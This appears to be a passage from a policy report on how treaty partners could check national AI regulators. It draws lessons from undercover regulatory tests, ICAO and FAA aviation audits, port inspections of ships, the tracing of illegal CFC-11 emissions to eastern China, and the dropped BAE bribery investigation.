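An inspectorate could test an AI regulator in much the same way. It could set up a fictitious start-up that applies to train a model and splits one large run into three smaller ones, to see whether the regulator objects. It could also have someone pose as an informant and report a hidden run, then check whether officials look for independent evidence or only question the company, as Japan's trade ministry did with Toshiba Machine.

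Undercover tests would work best when the testers pose as a small company, because a regulator would know each of the ten or so frontier developers by name. A convincing new frontier developer would need thousands of chips, a great deal of money and senior researchers already known in the field. Undercover tests would also be a poor way to detect regulatory capture, because the testers could not pose as the country's largest developer.

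Testers could instead ask a real developer to plant a fault in its own filings, such as leaving a training run off its list, to see whether the regulator notices. Only a few people at the company would know. The company would have to give an outside body a sealed description of the fault beforehand, because otherwise a company caught hiding a real run could claim it was a test. But a developer with a friendly regulator has little reason to volunteer. The treaty could make participation a condition of every licence, although the company could still warn the regulator privately.

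The small number of developers also limits what the results can show. Suppose the inspectorate plants five faults in a year and the regulator finds them all. A regulator that catches half of such faults would find all five 3% of the time, while one that catches 80% would do so 33% of the time. Five successes are therefore good evidence that the regulator is not very poor, but they cannot distinguish a fairly good regulator from an excellent one. More tests would make the result more conclusive, but with so few companies filing, officials would soon learn to recognise the tests.

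Undercover tests by foreign inspectors would also raise a problem of consent. GAO could deceive the NRC because it worked for Congress and a Senate subcommittee had asked for the first test. The academics had approval from a university ethics board, took only a few minutes of each firm's time and destroyed the information that identified individual firms. Foreign inspectors who sent forged documents to a government without its permission might face charges of fraud or spying.

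States could consent in the treaty to a certain number of unannounced tests each year and exempt the testers from prosecution. A national audit office could carry out the tests if it was independent of the government, with the treaty body choosing the cases and receiving the results directly. The tests would provide reasonable evidence about an incompetent regulator and weaker evidence about a captured one. They would be of little use against a government that was hiding a training run itself, because the government could pass the audit office's plans to the regulator.

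Undercover tests would be easier to keep secret from companies that rent out computing power, because there are far more of them than frontier developers. Testers could send these companies requests from invented customers, randomly varying the customer's country and the amount of computing requested, and record which companies asked who the customer was. The testers would not have to rent any chips. The regulator would not know about individual requests, but the results would show whether the companies it supervises follow its rules.

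## Audits of aviation regulators and port inspections of ships

When an airliner lands abroad, the country it lands in relies on a foreign regulator to have checked the airline, the pilots and the aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, has audited these regulators since 1999. Its auditors assess states, as FATF's do, but reduce the result to a percentage. Shipping uses a cruder method that avoids some of the audits' weaknesses. Inspectors board foreign ships in port, and a country's grade depends on how many of its ships they detain.

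### Scoring a regulator out of 100

ICAO divides a state's oversight of aviation into eight "critical elements". The table gives the average score for each across 159 states, from ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*.

| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| 2. Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% |
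| 3. An authority with enough money and staff | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| 4. Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| 5. Technical guidance and tools | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| 7. Surveillance of licence holders | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| 8. Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

Auditors work through a standard list of "protocol questions", which numbered 790 in the audits of 2022 to 2024. They mark each answer satisfactory or not, and leave out questions that don't apply, such as those on aircraft design in a country that makes no aircraft. ICAO calls the resulting score "effective implementation":

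effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

If 700 questions apply to a country and the auditors are satisfied on 490 of them, the country scores 70%. Every question has the same weight, so a country could gain as much by writing a missing training manual as by starting to inspect airlines it had ignored. ICAO therefore calculates two more scores, one for the questions that matter most for safety and one for the last three elements, which cover how the regulator deals with companies.

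Between 2014 and 2024, the average score rose by 3.7 points for those last three elements and by 9.6 points for the first five. FATF's reviews also found that laws were stronger than supervision. A government with enough money can hire and train inspectors, but acting on their findings may require it to ground an airline.

A country's score can change a lot from one audit to the next. Where ICAO had audited a state more than once, the score rose in 50 cases, by 21 points on average, and fell in 39, by an average of 15 points. Some of these changes reflect the auditors' methods. New Zealand's score fell to 70.05% in 2025, in its first full audit since 2006, and the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand (2026) attributes the result to a more systematic approach by ICAO. Canada's score fell from 95 in 2005 to 64 in a later, confidential audit that reached the press. According to AVweb's *Canada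 Barely Passes ICAO Audit*, Canadian airlines replied that the auditors had examined regulatory oversight and not the safety of aircraft, which is correct but does not defend the regulator.

If auditors find a more urgent weakness, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern". According to ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, this means that the state's oversight is too weak to ensure that airlines and airports meet ICAO's standards, not necessarily that a particular airline or airport is unsafe. ICAO gives the details to all its member states, which can decide whether to restrict the country's airlines. At the end of 2024, nine of these concerns remained unresolved in six countries: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe (ICAO, 2025).

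States can put off an audit. Between 2022 and 2024, ICAO postponed ten planned activities at the request of the states concerned. Many requests came too late for the agency to prepare an audit of another country instead.

### How Thailand regained its rating

In 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up its own programme for rating foreign regulators. Inspectors and a lawyer typically spend a week in the country, using a checklist built on the same eight elements. A country gets Category 1 only if it meets ICAO's standards on all eight; otherwise it gets Category 2, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones or start sharing flights with American airlines.

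Both ICAO and the FAA found Thailand's aviation oversight deficient in 2015. ICAO gave the country a red flag that June after an audit with 572 findings, 33 of which the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand counts as significant safety concerns. The country scored 34.2%. The FAA then put Thailand in Category 2, partly because of a shortage of technical officers, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025).

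Until then, one government department had regulated aviation, run airports and investigated accidents. That October the government split it into three, so that the new regulator no longer ran airports or investigated accidents its own mistakes might have helped cause. The regulator rewrote its rules, recruited technical staff and made every airline that flew abroad reapply for its certificate. This last step probably mattered most to other countries, because a certificate from the old department was weak evidence that an airline was safe.

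ICAO sent a team to check the changes in September 2017 and lifted the red flag the following month, although Thailand still had 463 findings and a score of only 41%. The end of a red flag therefore means only that a regulator has dealt with its most dangerous failings. Thailand's score reached 65% about a year and a half later.

The American restrictions lasted much longer. The FAA began a reassessment in November 2024 and listed 36 problems. Thailand resolved them by March 2025 and regained Category 1 on 22 April, according to the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025). That autumn it received a preliminary score of 91.35% in a new ICAO audit, as The Thaiger's *Thailand flies high with top marks in aviation safety audit* reported.

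It is hard to tell how much of this the FAA's sanction achieved, because ICAO's red flag came in the same year and the government began reforms within months. Thailand also had foreign help, including from the technical arm of Britain's aviation regulator. Mexico recovered from an FAA downgrade in 28 months (May 2021 to September 2023), and the FAA sent experts several times to help, according to the agency's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). Mexico may have had fewer problems to fix, or its airlines may have had more to gain from new American routes.

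The FAA can act without an international vote because, under aviation's founding treaty, scheduled foreign airlines need a state's permission to fly to it. The threat of refusal works because airlines want access to the American market. A small country could refuse new flights from the United States, but American airlines would lose little business. The FAA's programme also doesn't rate the FAA itself.

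### The FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

The United States scored 91 in its 2007 ICAO audit, when the global average was 56. The FAA's acting head said the result "validates our systems approach to safety", according to Occupational Health & Safety's *U.S. Aviation System Shines in ICAO Audit* (2008).

In March 2017 the FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. China, the European Union and several other authorities had previously let the aircraft fly, but after the second crash they grounded it before the FAA did so on 13 March. Each could ban the aircraft from its own airspace without the FAA's agreement, whereas a government worried about a dangerous AI training run abroad has no comparable power to stop it.

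The FAA then invited outsiders to review its work. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, had members from NASA, the FAA and nine other aviation authorities, including those of China, the European Union and Indonesia. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), concentrates on MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the stabiliser, a horizontal surface on the tail. According to preliminary accident reports, MCAS did this on both flights.

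Boeing had used an earlier version of MCAS on a military tanker. For the 737 MAX, it first wrote the software to work only at high speeds, then extended it to low speeds during flight tests. It did not update its safety assessment because it thought high speeds were the critical case. The panel found no documented safety analysis of the later versions, including the one the FAA certified. The software lacked safeguards such as comparing several sensors, and Boeing relied on pilots to correct any error. But the draft pilots' manual no longer mentioned MCAS, so the FAA board that set pilot training requirements was not fully aware of what the software did.

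Boeing's own employees did much of the checking. American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people in the industry, and Boeing had a unit of about 1,500 people to do this work. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme. The FAA initially delegated about 40% of the project's certification plans to Boeing and handed over more as the work went on. It first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review but later delegated those too.

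The panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, and that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It also reported signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Boeing's procedures required these employees to try to solve any problem inside the company before going to the FAA's experts.

AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* describes Boeing as "effectively auditing its own design". The international panel was more careful, noting that most aviation authorities delegate work to industry and saying that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator supervises it properly. An AI regulator would probably have to delegate too, since few people outside the frontier developers can assess a frontier model.

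Supervision failed in at least two ways in this case. The FAA didn't know how the software had changed, and it had too few experienced engineers to find out. The evidence that Boeing had captured the FAA is weaker, because the pressure the panel described fell on Boeing's employees. The FAA had discovered this pressure in its own interviews and required Boeing to correct it. The panel recommended that the FAA look for recurring problems in its ten years of records on Boeing's unit, which suggests the FAA had not made full use of them.

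### Why a score of 91 gave no warning

The score was almost ten years old when the FAA approved the 737 MAX. ICAO did not audit the United States again until July 2024. ICAO chooses which countries to audit partly by their previous results, so the high score may have contributed to the delay. The panel traced the FAA's oversight records on Boeing's unit only as far back as 2009, two years after the audit.

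A more recent audit might not have helped much. ICAO's seventh element covers how a regulator supervises the people it delegates work to, so auditors had a reason to ask about Boeing. But each unsatisfactory answer out of 790 lowers the score by 0.13 points. Ten unsatisfactory answers about delegation would have lowered the FAA's score by only 1.3 points, leaving it far above the average.

ICAO's auditors also have little time. They had nine working days in 2024 to audit the United States, which had 1,420 approved aircraft manufacturers and 8,371 people and organisations doing delegated work, according to *USOAP Audit of the United States*, ICAO's slides on lessons from the audit. The panel that reviewed the 737 MAX spent two weeks on the certification documents for one aircraft's flight controls and still found it difficult to tell whether Boeing had fully shown that it met the rules. ICAO's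 auditors could confirm that the FAA had a procedure for reviewing safety assessments, but they could hardly judge how well it had reviewed any particular assessment.

The United States spent 18 months preparing for the 2024 visit. It held mock audits, made training videos for the officials whom auditors would interview, and looked for weak points to fix in advance. Preparation like this can bring real improvements, but auditors then see the regulator at its best, a difficulty that FATF's assessors share.

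The score may also have been about right. The panel noted that the United States had recorded only one airline passenger death in more than ten years. A regulator can be very good on average and still fail badly with one company, and a percentage that covers pilots, airports and air traffic control will barely reflect that failure. In AI, most of the risk could come from the regulator's relationship with one or two developers. Trager and colleagues propose certifying states for AI oversight partly on ICAO's model, and that certification would therefore need more than an overall score.

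The FAA lowers a foreign regulator's rating if the regulator fails on any one element. A similar rule in an AI treaty would help to prevent strong areas from hiding a weak one, but auditors would still have to find the weakness. Foreign experts could look for it by following a single approval from the company's first application to the regulator's decision, as the 737 MAX panel did, but without waiting for an accident. The treaty body could review one licence from each country this way every year. The 737 MAX review took 29 people about five months and depended on Boeing's cooperation, so the treaty body could not do many such reviews, and it would need a right of access to companies' files.

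### Judging a country by its ships

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of the country where its owner registered it. That country, the flag state, must make sure the ship is safe, even if the ship never visits its ports. Other governments therefore inspect foreign ships that call at their ports, and can detain a dangerous one until its owner repairs it. Most European coastal states and Canada coordinate these inspections through the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU).

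The Paris MoU also uses the results of port inspections to grade flag states. The grade is based on how many of a state's ships inspectors have detained over three years, not on its laws or budget. The flag state has little opportunity to prepare because inspectors choose which ships to check and work in their own countries' ports.

Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) sets out the method. Let N be the number of inspections of a country's ships, and p the share of detentions that the Paris MoU regards as acceptable, which is 7%. The two limits are

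N·p ± 0.5 ± z·√(N·p·(1−p))

with plus signs for the upper limit and minus signs for the lower one. The square root is the amount by which the number of detentions would typically vary by chance, and z = 1.645 sets the statistical certainty at 95%. The 0.5 adjusts for the fact that detentions come in whole numbers. A country above the upper limit goes on the black list, one below the lower limit goes on the white list, and the rest are grey.

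For a country with 100 inspections, the expected number of detentions is 7 and the standard deviation is 2.55. The upper limit is 7 + 0.5 + 4.2 = 11.7, so 12 or more detentions put the country on the black list. The lower limit is 7 − 0.5 − 4.2 = 2.3, so 2 or fewer detentions put it on the white list. A country whose true detention rate was exactly 7% would have about a 5% chance of landing on the black list. If its true rate were 14%, the chance would be 76%.

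The Paris MoU ranks countries within each list by repeating the calculation with stricter or looser values of p, in steps of three percentage points. A country with 20 detentions in 100 inspections would be above the upper limit when p is 7%, 10% or 13%, but not when it is 16%, so the Paris MoU would class it as "high risk", the second-worst level.

A country's grade over-represents its worst ships, because inspectors visit high-risk ships about every six months and low-risk ones only every two or three years. The method also depends on ships travelling to the inspectors. Companies do sell AI models abroad, and a foreign regulator could test those models without asking the developer's government. But the tests would reveal little about whether the home regulator had supervised the training, and a company could keep its most capable model at home.

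### Too few companies to grade a country

With few inspections, the formula can say very little. The table shows how the limits change with the number of inspections.

| Inspections | Detentions allowed on the white list | Detentions that lead to the black list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | White list impossible | 2 or more |
| 30 | White list impossible | 5 or more |
| 50 | 0 | 7 or more |
| 100 | 2 or fewer | 12 or more |
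| 500 | 25 or fewer | 45 or more |

If inspectors visited each of a country's five AI developers once, the expected number of violations would be 5 × 0.07 = 0.35, and the lower limit would be 0.35 − 0.5 − 0.94 = −1.09. A country can't have fewer than zero violations, so it would stay on the grey list even if inspectors found none. It would need 50 inspections without a violation to reach the white list. The Paris MoU does not apply the formula to countries with fewer than 30 inspections.

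The formula's caution is justified. If each visit had a 30% chance of finding a violation, which would be a terrible record, five visits would still find none about one time in six. The black list isn't much more reliable with so few visits. A country with a true violation rate of 14%, twice the acceptable level, would have only a 15% chance of reaching the two violations needed to be listed.

Counting training runs instead of companies would give a larger sample. Inspecting 20 runs at each of the five developers would produce 100 results, which would be enough for the formula if the inspections were independent, meaning that one result did not help predict the next. But runs at the same company share managers, software and lawyers. If a developer hides one run from its regulator, it has probably hidden others, and if its first ten runs are in order, the eleventh probably is too.

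Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent inspections that would be equally informative. If inspectors examine m runs at each company, and r is the correlation between the results for two runs at the same company, then

effective sample size = total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1)·r)

When r is 0, the runs are independent and all 100 count in full. When r is 1, every run at a company gives the same result, so the 100 runs are worth only five independent ones. They are worth about 10 when r is 0.5 and about 34 when r is 0.1. With r at 0.1, inspectors could examine any number of runs at the five companies and still have the equivalent of fewer than 50 independent runs.

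Inspection results are not fully independent either, since one owner may have several ships and inspectors see the same ship more than once. But a large fleet usually has many owners, so one bad company has less effect on the country's grade.

Visits to data centres could provide a better sample if many companies ran the sites. Inspectors would get far more independent evidence in a country with 40 operators than in one with five developers, at least about how well the regulator supervises data centres. If three cloud companies ran most of the sites, the sample would again include too few independent companies. Repeat visits to a site would add less evidence than visits to new ones, although they could show whether the operator had corrected earlier faults.

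Even with a larger sample, treaty partners would have to decide what share of violations is acceptable. The Paris MoU can tolerate a 7% detention rate because inspectors usually find a ship's defects before it sinks, and the owner can repair them. For unlicensed training runs above a dangerous threshold, treaty partners would want a much lower rate. If they set the acceptable rate, p, at 1%, a country would need about 360 clean inspections to reach the white list. Counting every run equally would also be a mistake, because a company could comply on 99 small runs and break the rules on the one dangerous run.

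Because there are so few frontier developers, inspectors would do better to examine all the largest runs and investigate each violation. The Paris MoU's method would count a violation against the country even if the regulator had already found and penalised it. A violation the regulator missed could trigger a review of how it supervised the company responsible, like the review that followed the 737 MAX crashes.

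## The banned gas traced to eastern China

The Montreal Protocol is the 1987 treaty on gases that damage the ozone layer. Scientists can measure all companies' combined emissions of these gases without visiting any of them, because the gases mix into the air everyone shares. Port inspectors, by contrast, can judge a country only by the ships that reach them. In 2018, scientists reported that someone was probably making CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, although the treaty had required production to end worldwide by 2010. Much of it turned out to come from eastern China.

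On paper, China supervised its industry thoroughly. According to *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024), companies needed a quota licence from the environment ministry to produce, import or export these gases, and had to register their sale, use and disposal. Local officials carried out regular inspections and unannounced spot checks. China had received the largest share of the fund that helps developing countries comply, and until 2018 it had a record of full compliance.

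### A decline that slowed

CFC-11 leaks out of old foam for decades, so emissions continue after production stops. Meanwhile, sunlight high in the atmosphere slowly destroys the gas, and a molecule lasts about 57.5 years on average. Scientists can therefore work out how much is still escaping:

emissions = amount destroyed − fall in the atmospheric total

Suppose the atmosphere holds 5.5 million tonnes of the gas. About 96,000 tonnes (5.5 million ÷ 57.5) break down in a year. If the total falls by only 42,000 tonnes, another 54,000 tonnes must have entered the air.

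The concentration of CFC-11 fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) calculated that yearly emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, from about 54,000 tonnes to 67,000.

The decline could also have slowed because the atmosphere was destroying less of the gas. The researchers simulated the effect of real weather and found that this might explain up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also grown by 50%, which happened in the simulations only when emissions rose. After 2012, autumn air that was rich in CFC-11 at an observatory in Hawaii also began to contain high levels of other industrial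 gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts.

Old foam was an unlikely source, because it would have had to leak about twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier. The more likely source was new production that no government had reported. Comparing states' declarations with one another, as the chemical weapons inspectorate does with trade figures, would probably not have exposed this production, because the declarations consistently showed production close to zero.

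### What foam makers told a buyer

Less than two months later, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, published interviews with Chinese foam companies, conducted by researchers posing as buyers. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) reports evidence that 18 companies in ten provinces used CFC-11. McLaughlin (2018) reports that EIA approached 21 companies, while Global Insulation's *Investigation links chlorofluorocarbon rise to Chinese foam producers* reports 25. The share is high either way, but EIA did not choose the companies at random, and salespeople may have exaggerated to win orders.

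The companies' motive was mostly money. One representative said the legal alternative cost 1,000 yuan (about $150) more per tonne, according to Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a “massive crime”*. China tightened its building standards in 2012 and started to phase out that alternative in 2013. EIA thinks these changes raised its price and drove companies back to CFC-11. Regulators could have expected some evasion when they made the legal product more expensive.

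EIA estimated that these practices released between 10,300 and 12,200 tonnes a year, which is within the range from the atmospheric study. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because EIA already knew the figure it was trying to explain. EIA's later laboratory tests are better evidence. They detected CFC-11 in foam samples from companies it had investigated, according to its report *Tip of the Iceberg*.

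### Following the wind back

To trace the gas, scientists used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Clean ocean air gives each station a steady background reading, and air from industrial areas adds peaks. A computer model used weather records to work out where the air in each peak had been over the previous days and how much each area could have added to the reading.

Suppose two provinces emit *a* and *b* thousand tonnes a year. On Monday the wind blows mostly across the first province, so each thousand tonnes emitted there adds 3 parts per trillion to the reading, and each thousand tonnes from the second adds 1. On Tuesday it is the other way round. If the station measures 7 parts per trillion above background on Monday and 5 on Tuesday, then

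3a + b = 7
a + 3b = 5

and so a = 2 and b = 1. One reading could not have separated the two provinces, but the wind changes direction, and a station collects readings for years. If the wind never crossed the second province on its way to the station, *b* would drop out of both equations and nobody could calculate it.

Real calculations involve many more areas and rely on imperfect wind models, so the results have wide margins of error. Rigby, Park and colleagues found in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019) that eastern mainland China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000. Most of the increase came from Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces, according to the researchers' Dialogue Earth article, *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

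Eastern China accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise in emissions of the gas. Nobody has located the source of the rest, partly because few monitoring stations cover Africa, South America or other parts of Asia.

### From denial to a crackdown

China first responded at a treaty meeting in July 2018, where its representative called EIA's accusations "baseless" and said that an initial investigation did not support them. The following month, according to EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*, the Chinese embassy in London said that officials had checked 19 companies, found no CFCs at 12 and CFC-11 at one, and were still investigating the other six. They had also found two illegal producers.

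By November, China was describing its own monitoring system as "extremely weak". Other governments had put China under some pressure. Japan, for example, had said it might be difficult to keep supporting the treaty's fund at the same level if developing countries were still producing the gas.

The ministry inspected 1,172 companies between August and October 2018 and tested products from 394 of them, according to China's own account in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). Yang reports that the ministry found CFC-11 in products from ten companies, about 2.5% of those tested. EIA's interviews had suggested that most of the industry used CFC-11. Both samples were biased, the ministry's because its inspections came after months of publicity, which gave companies time to switch. The atmospheric measurements fit widespread use much better than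 a few isolated offenders.

Officials also destroyed three hidden plants, one of them behind a seafood workshop, and found about 43 tonnes of CFC-11 at two of them. Technical experts advising the treaty's parties estimated that illegal production had reached 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year. At the lower figure, 43 tonnes is less than ten hours' output. A plant's stock on one day is not a measure of its annual capacity, but EIA also concluded that the three sites were too small to explain the total.

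China's next measure was more promising because watching a few suppliers is far easier than testing the products of thousands of small foam makers. CFC-11 is made mainly from carbon tetrachloride, which only 16 companies in the country produced as a by-product. From June 2019 the ministry kept inspectors at these companies in two-week shifts and required automatic meters to track output.

The first criminal case involved Minghe Insulation Materials, which had used 850 tonnes of CFC-11 in three years. EIA's *China’s first prosecution for rogue ozone-killer gases* reports that one employee was sentenced to ten months in prison and that the company was fined 700,000 yuan and had 1.4 million yuan in profits confiscated. If Minghe saved 1,000 yuan a tonne by using CFC-11, it gained 850,000 yuan and lost 2.1 million in penalties. Leaving the prison sentence aside, a company that put its chance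 of getting caught below 40% would still expect to profit. China raised its penalties substantially in 2024.

### Emissions fall again

In *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) found that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000, between 2018 and 2019, to about their level before the illegal production began. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, 10,000 tonnes a year less than in 2014–2017.

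The instruments that exposed the violation also showed that most of it had stopped. Treaty partners did not have to rely on China's inspection figures, which would have led them to underestimate both the original problem and the improvement.

The measurements are less useful for explaining why companies stopped. Montzka and colleagues think enforcement in China and elsewhere was probably responsible. But eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride and another related gas fell one to two years before its CFC-11 emissions did, which suggests production had started to decline before the national crackdown. Some producers may have reacted to earlier local inspections or changes in price.

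Foam makers sealed much of the new gas inside insulation, where it will leak and do damage for decades. The 2021 study estimates that illegal production added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the world's stock of the gas. The range is wide because nobody knows how much companies made.

### Did officials know?

The air samples showed that CFC-11 emissions had risen and that a large part of the increase came from eastern China. Together with the hidden plants and the foam samples, they leave little doubt that companies there produced and used the gas, though air samples cannot show whether any official knew about it.

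Yang offers an innocent explanation for the national regulator's failure. About 50 companies legally produced ozone-depleting substances, and officials inspected them often. But the foam industry consisted of many small firms, and the illegal gas reached them already blended into another ingredient, so inspectors had to test the blend to find it. They had no equipment or procedure for this because they did not expect anyone to return to a gas the country had abandoned. The underground plants never applied for licences, so the licensing system did not cover them.

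There is some evidence of local corruption. One company representative told EIA that local environmental officers phoned before inspections and told him to shut the factory. Another company reportedly kept a stock of the legal alternative "just for show". If both accounts are true, the ministry may not have known about the banned gas while some local officers protected the companies. But these are unverified remarks to people posing as customers, and they do not show how common such warnings were.

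The treaty's parties could have found China in breach without establishing what its officials knew, because the protocol limits how much each country produces. They never did, and China avoided any formal attribution or penalty, which Yang credits to its quick response and detailed reports. This leniency may encourage other governments to cooperate, but it also meant that nobody outside China formally examined how the supervision had failed.

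### Regions without a station

The CFC-11 emissions might have gone unnoticed for longer if the factories had been upwind of different countries. In 2024 the treaty's parties set aside $400,000 to assess sites for new monitoring stations, according to NRDC, an American environmental group. A presentation by the Ozone Secretariat shows that by March 2026 the advisers had chosen five priority regions and were about to ask which governments there might host a station. The trade publication Refindustry reports that a later meeting approved $9.25 million for three pilot projects.

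Existing monitoring is also at risk. Much of it depends on two American agencies, and several governments have warned against leaving the work to "just one country", according to IISD. In September 2026, the World Meteorological Organization warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026).

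Measured emissions of some newer gases differ from reported emissions, and how to respond is contentious, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). IGSD (2024), an environmental policy institute, reports that China now requires large by-product makers to connect automatic monitors to a government system. That should help the regulator, but other countries will still need their own measurements to check how the regulator uses the data.

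### Looking for AI training from outside

Foam makers cannot stop CFC-11 from escaping into the atmosphere, and because legal production was close to zero, a lasting rise in emissions pointed to a violation. An AI treaty would have no equivalent signal. Satellite images can show a large data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but most of what happens inside is legal, so finding a busy data centre would not by itself point to a violation.

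A site's power use limits how much computing it could have done. Suppose a treaty requires a licence for any training run above 10²⁶ operations. A site draws 100 megawatts, and each of its chips uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The site can run about 71,000 chips and could reach the threshold in roughly 40 days. A 10-megawatt site would need more than a year. Treaty partners could therefore give small sites less attention, unless a company had linked ten of them together.

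For the larger site, the calculation shows only that an illegal run was possible. The operator might have spent those 40 days answering customers' questions, or training a model with a licence and every required safety test. The electricity bill could be the same in all three cases. Sales records could show treaty partners that a country has more chips than its declared data centres hold, but neither those records nor a count of chips on site would show what the chips computed.

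*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a comparable problem in the 1963 nuclear test-ban negotiations. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so both sides accepted that on-site inspections would sometimes be necessary. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

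Daley considers large training runs reasonably visible but says that finding out how a data centre was used would require logs or other access. That access can expose secrets. For example, records of when chips were available or out of service might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. By contrast, an air sample taken in South Korea revealed no Chinese company's trade secrets and required no permission from Beijing.

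Negotiators could make satellite and power evidence more useful by regulating what it can detect. If the treaty required states to declare every data centre above 50 megawatts, an undeclared one would be a violation, whatever its chips were doing. Finding one would also show that the regulator had either missed it or failed to report it. Checking whether the runs at declared sites had licences would still require inspectors, or instruments inside the data centres.

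Fast detection also matters more for AI. CFC-11 emissions started to rise in 2013, and scientists published the discovery in 2018. The ozone layer could withstand that delay, but a developer can train a model and copy it within months. Daley points out that if the other side detects the training run only after that, it learns what happened but gets no warning. Satellites might reveal a violation earlier than the air samples did, because a large data centre takes many months to build, and other governments could ask what it is for before the first training run begins.

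## When a state is slow to act against its own large companies

China's regulator could plausibly say it had not known what the foam makers were using. British prosecutors could not claim ignorance when they dropped a bribery investigation into BAE Systems, the country's largest arms maker, in 2006. Ireland's data protection regulator could not claim it either, because it had been investigating WhatsApp and Facebook for years. Critics accused both authorities of going easy on companies that mattered to their national economies. Britain's treaty partners could only criticise it, but Ireland's fellow regulators could overrule its decisions.

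### Reviews that the reviewed state cannot veto

The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, in force since 1999, requires each party to make it a crime to bribe foreign officials for business. It had 46 parties at the end of 2024, and Ukraine completed the legal steps to join in December 2026 (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine joins OECD anti-bribery pact*). The United States pressed for the convention because it was then the only country policing its companies' bribery abroad, according to *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle* (Bonucci and Maia Daniel, 2026). A government that prosecutes its own exporter may hand the contract to a foreign competitor, so each government is tempted to leave enforcement to the others. Governments with frontier AI developers would face much the same temptation under an AI treaty.

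The parties review one another in phases. The first phase covers whether a country's laws meet the convention, and the second covers how the country applies them. Later phases follow up on earlier recommendations and focus more on enforcement. Examiners from other countries visit, question officials, companies and campaigners, and draft a report for the Working Group on Bribery, on which all the parties sit. The group adopts reports by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot block the findings, according to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery*. The group cannot impose fines, but it publishes the reports and can issue a critical press release or send a high-level mission to a country that ignores them.

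Under Article 5 of the convention, investigations and prosecutions "shall not be influenced by considerations of national economic interest", by the possible effect on relations with another state, or by who the suspect is. The article doesn't mention national security, and Britain relied on that omission.

### Britain drops the BAE case

The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) was investigating alleged bribery in Al Yamamah, a huge arms deal between Britain and Saudi Arabia in which BAE was the contractor. In December 2005 the attorney general's office asked ministers whether the investigation was in the public interest, and quoted Article 5 in full. Ministers replied that the article might not apply to an "early view" of whether a case was viable. They also warned that the Saudis might take their business elsewhere, starting with a planned purchase of Typhoon fighter aircraft.

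The SFO continued its investigation. Campaigners said that in the autumn of 2006 Saudi officials threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism, and the government did not dispute their account in court. On 8 December the prime minister, Tony Blair, wrote to the attorney general. He acknowledged that Article 5 ruled out economic considerations, but mentioned the "critical difficulty" that the case was causing for the Typhoon negotiations. Six days later the SFO ended the investigation, citing national security.

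Examiners from Canada and France reconstructed these events for the OECD's *United Kingdom* (2008). They found that the SFO's director had relied mainly on the British ambassador to Saudi Arabia, who seemed to have taken part in the Typhoon negotiations. The SFO never consulted the security services directly. The attorney general met them on the day of the decision, and the head of those services thought only that the Saudis "might" withdraw their cooperation. The examiners saw almost no sign that the government had tried anything else, such as protesting to the Saudi government after the threats or asking allies for help.

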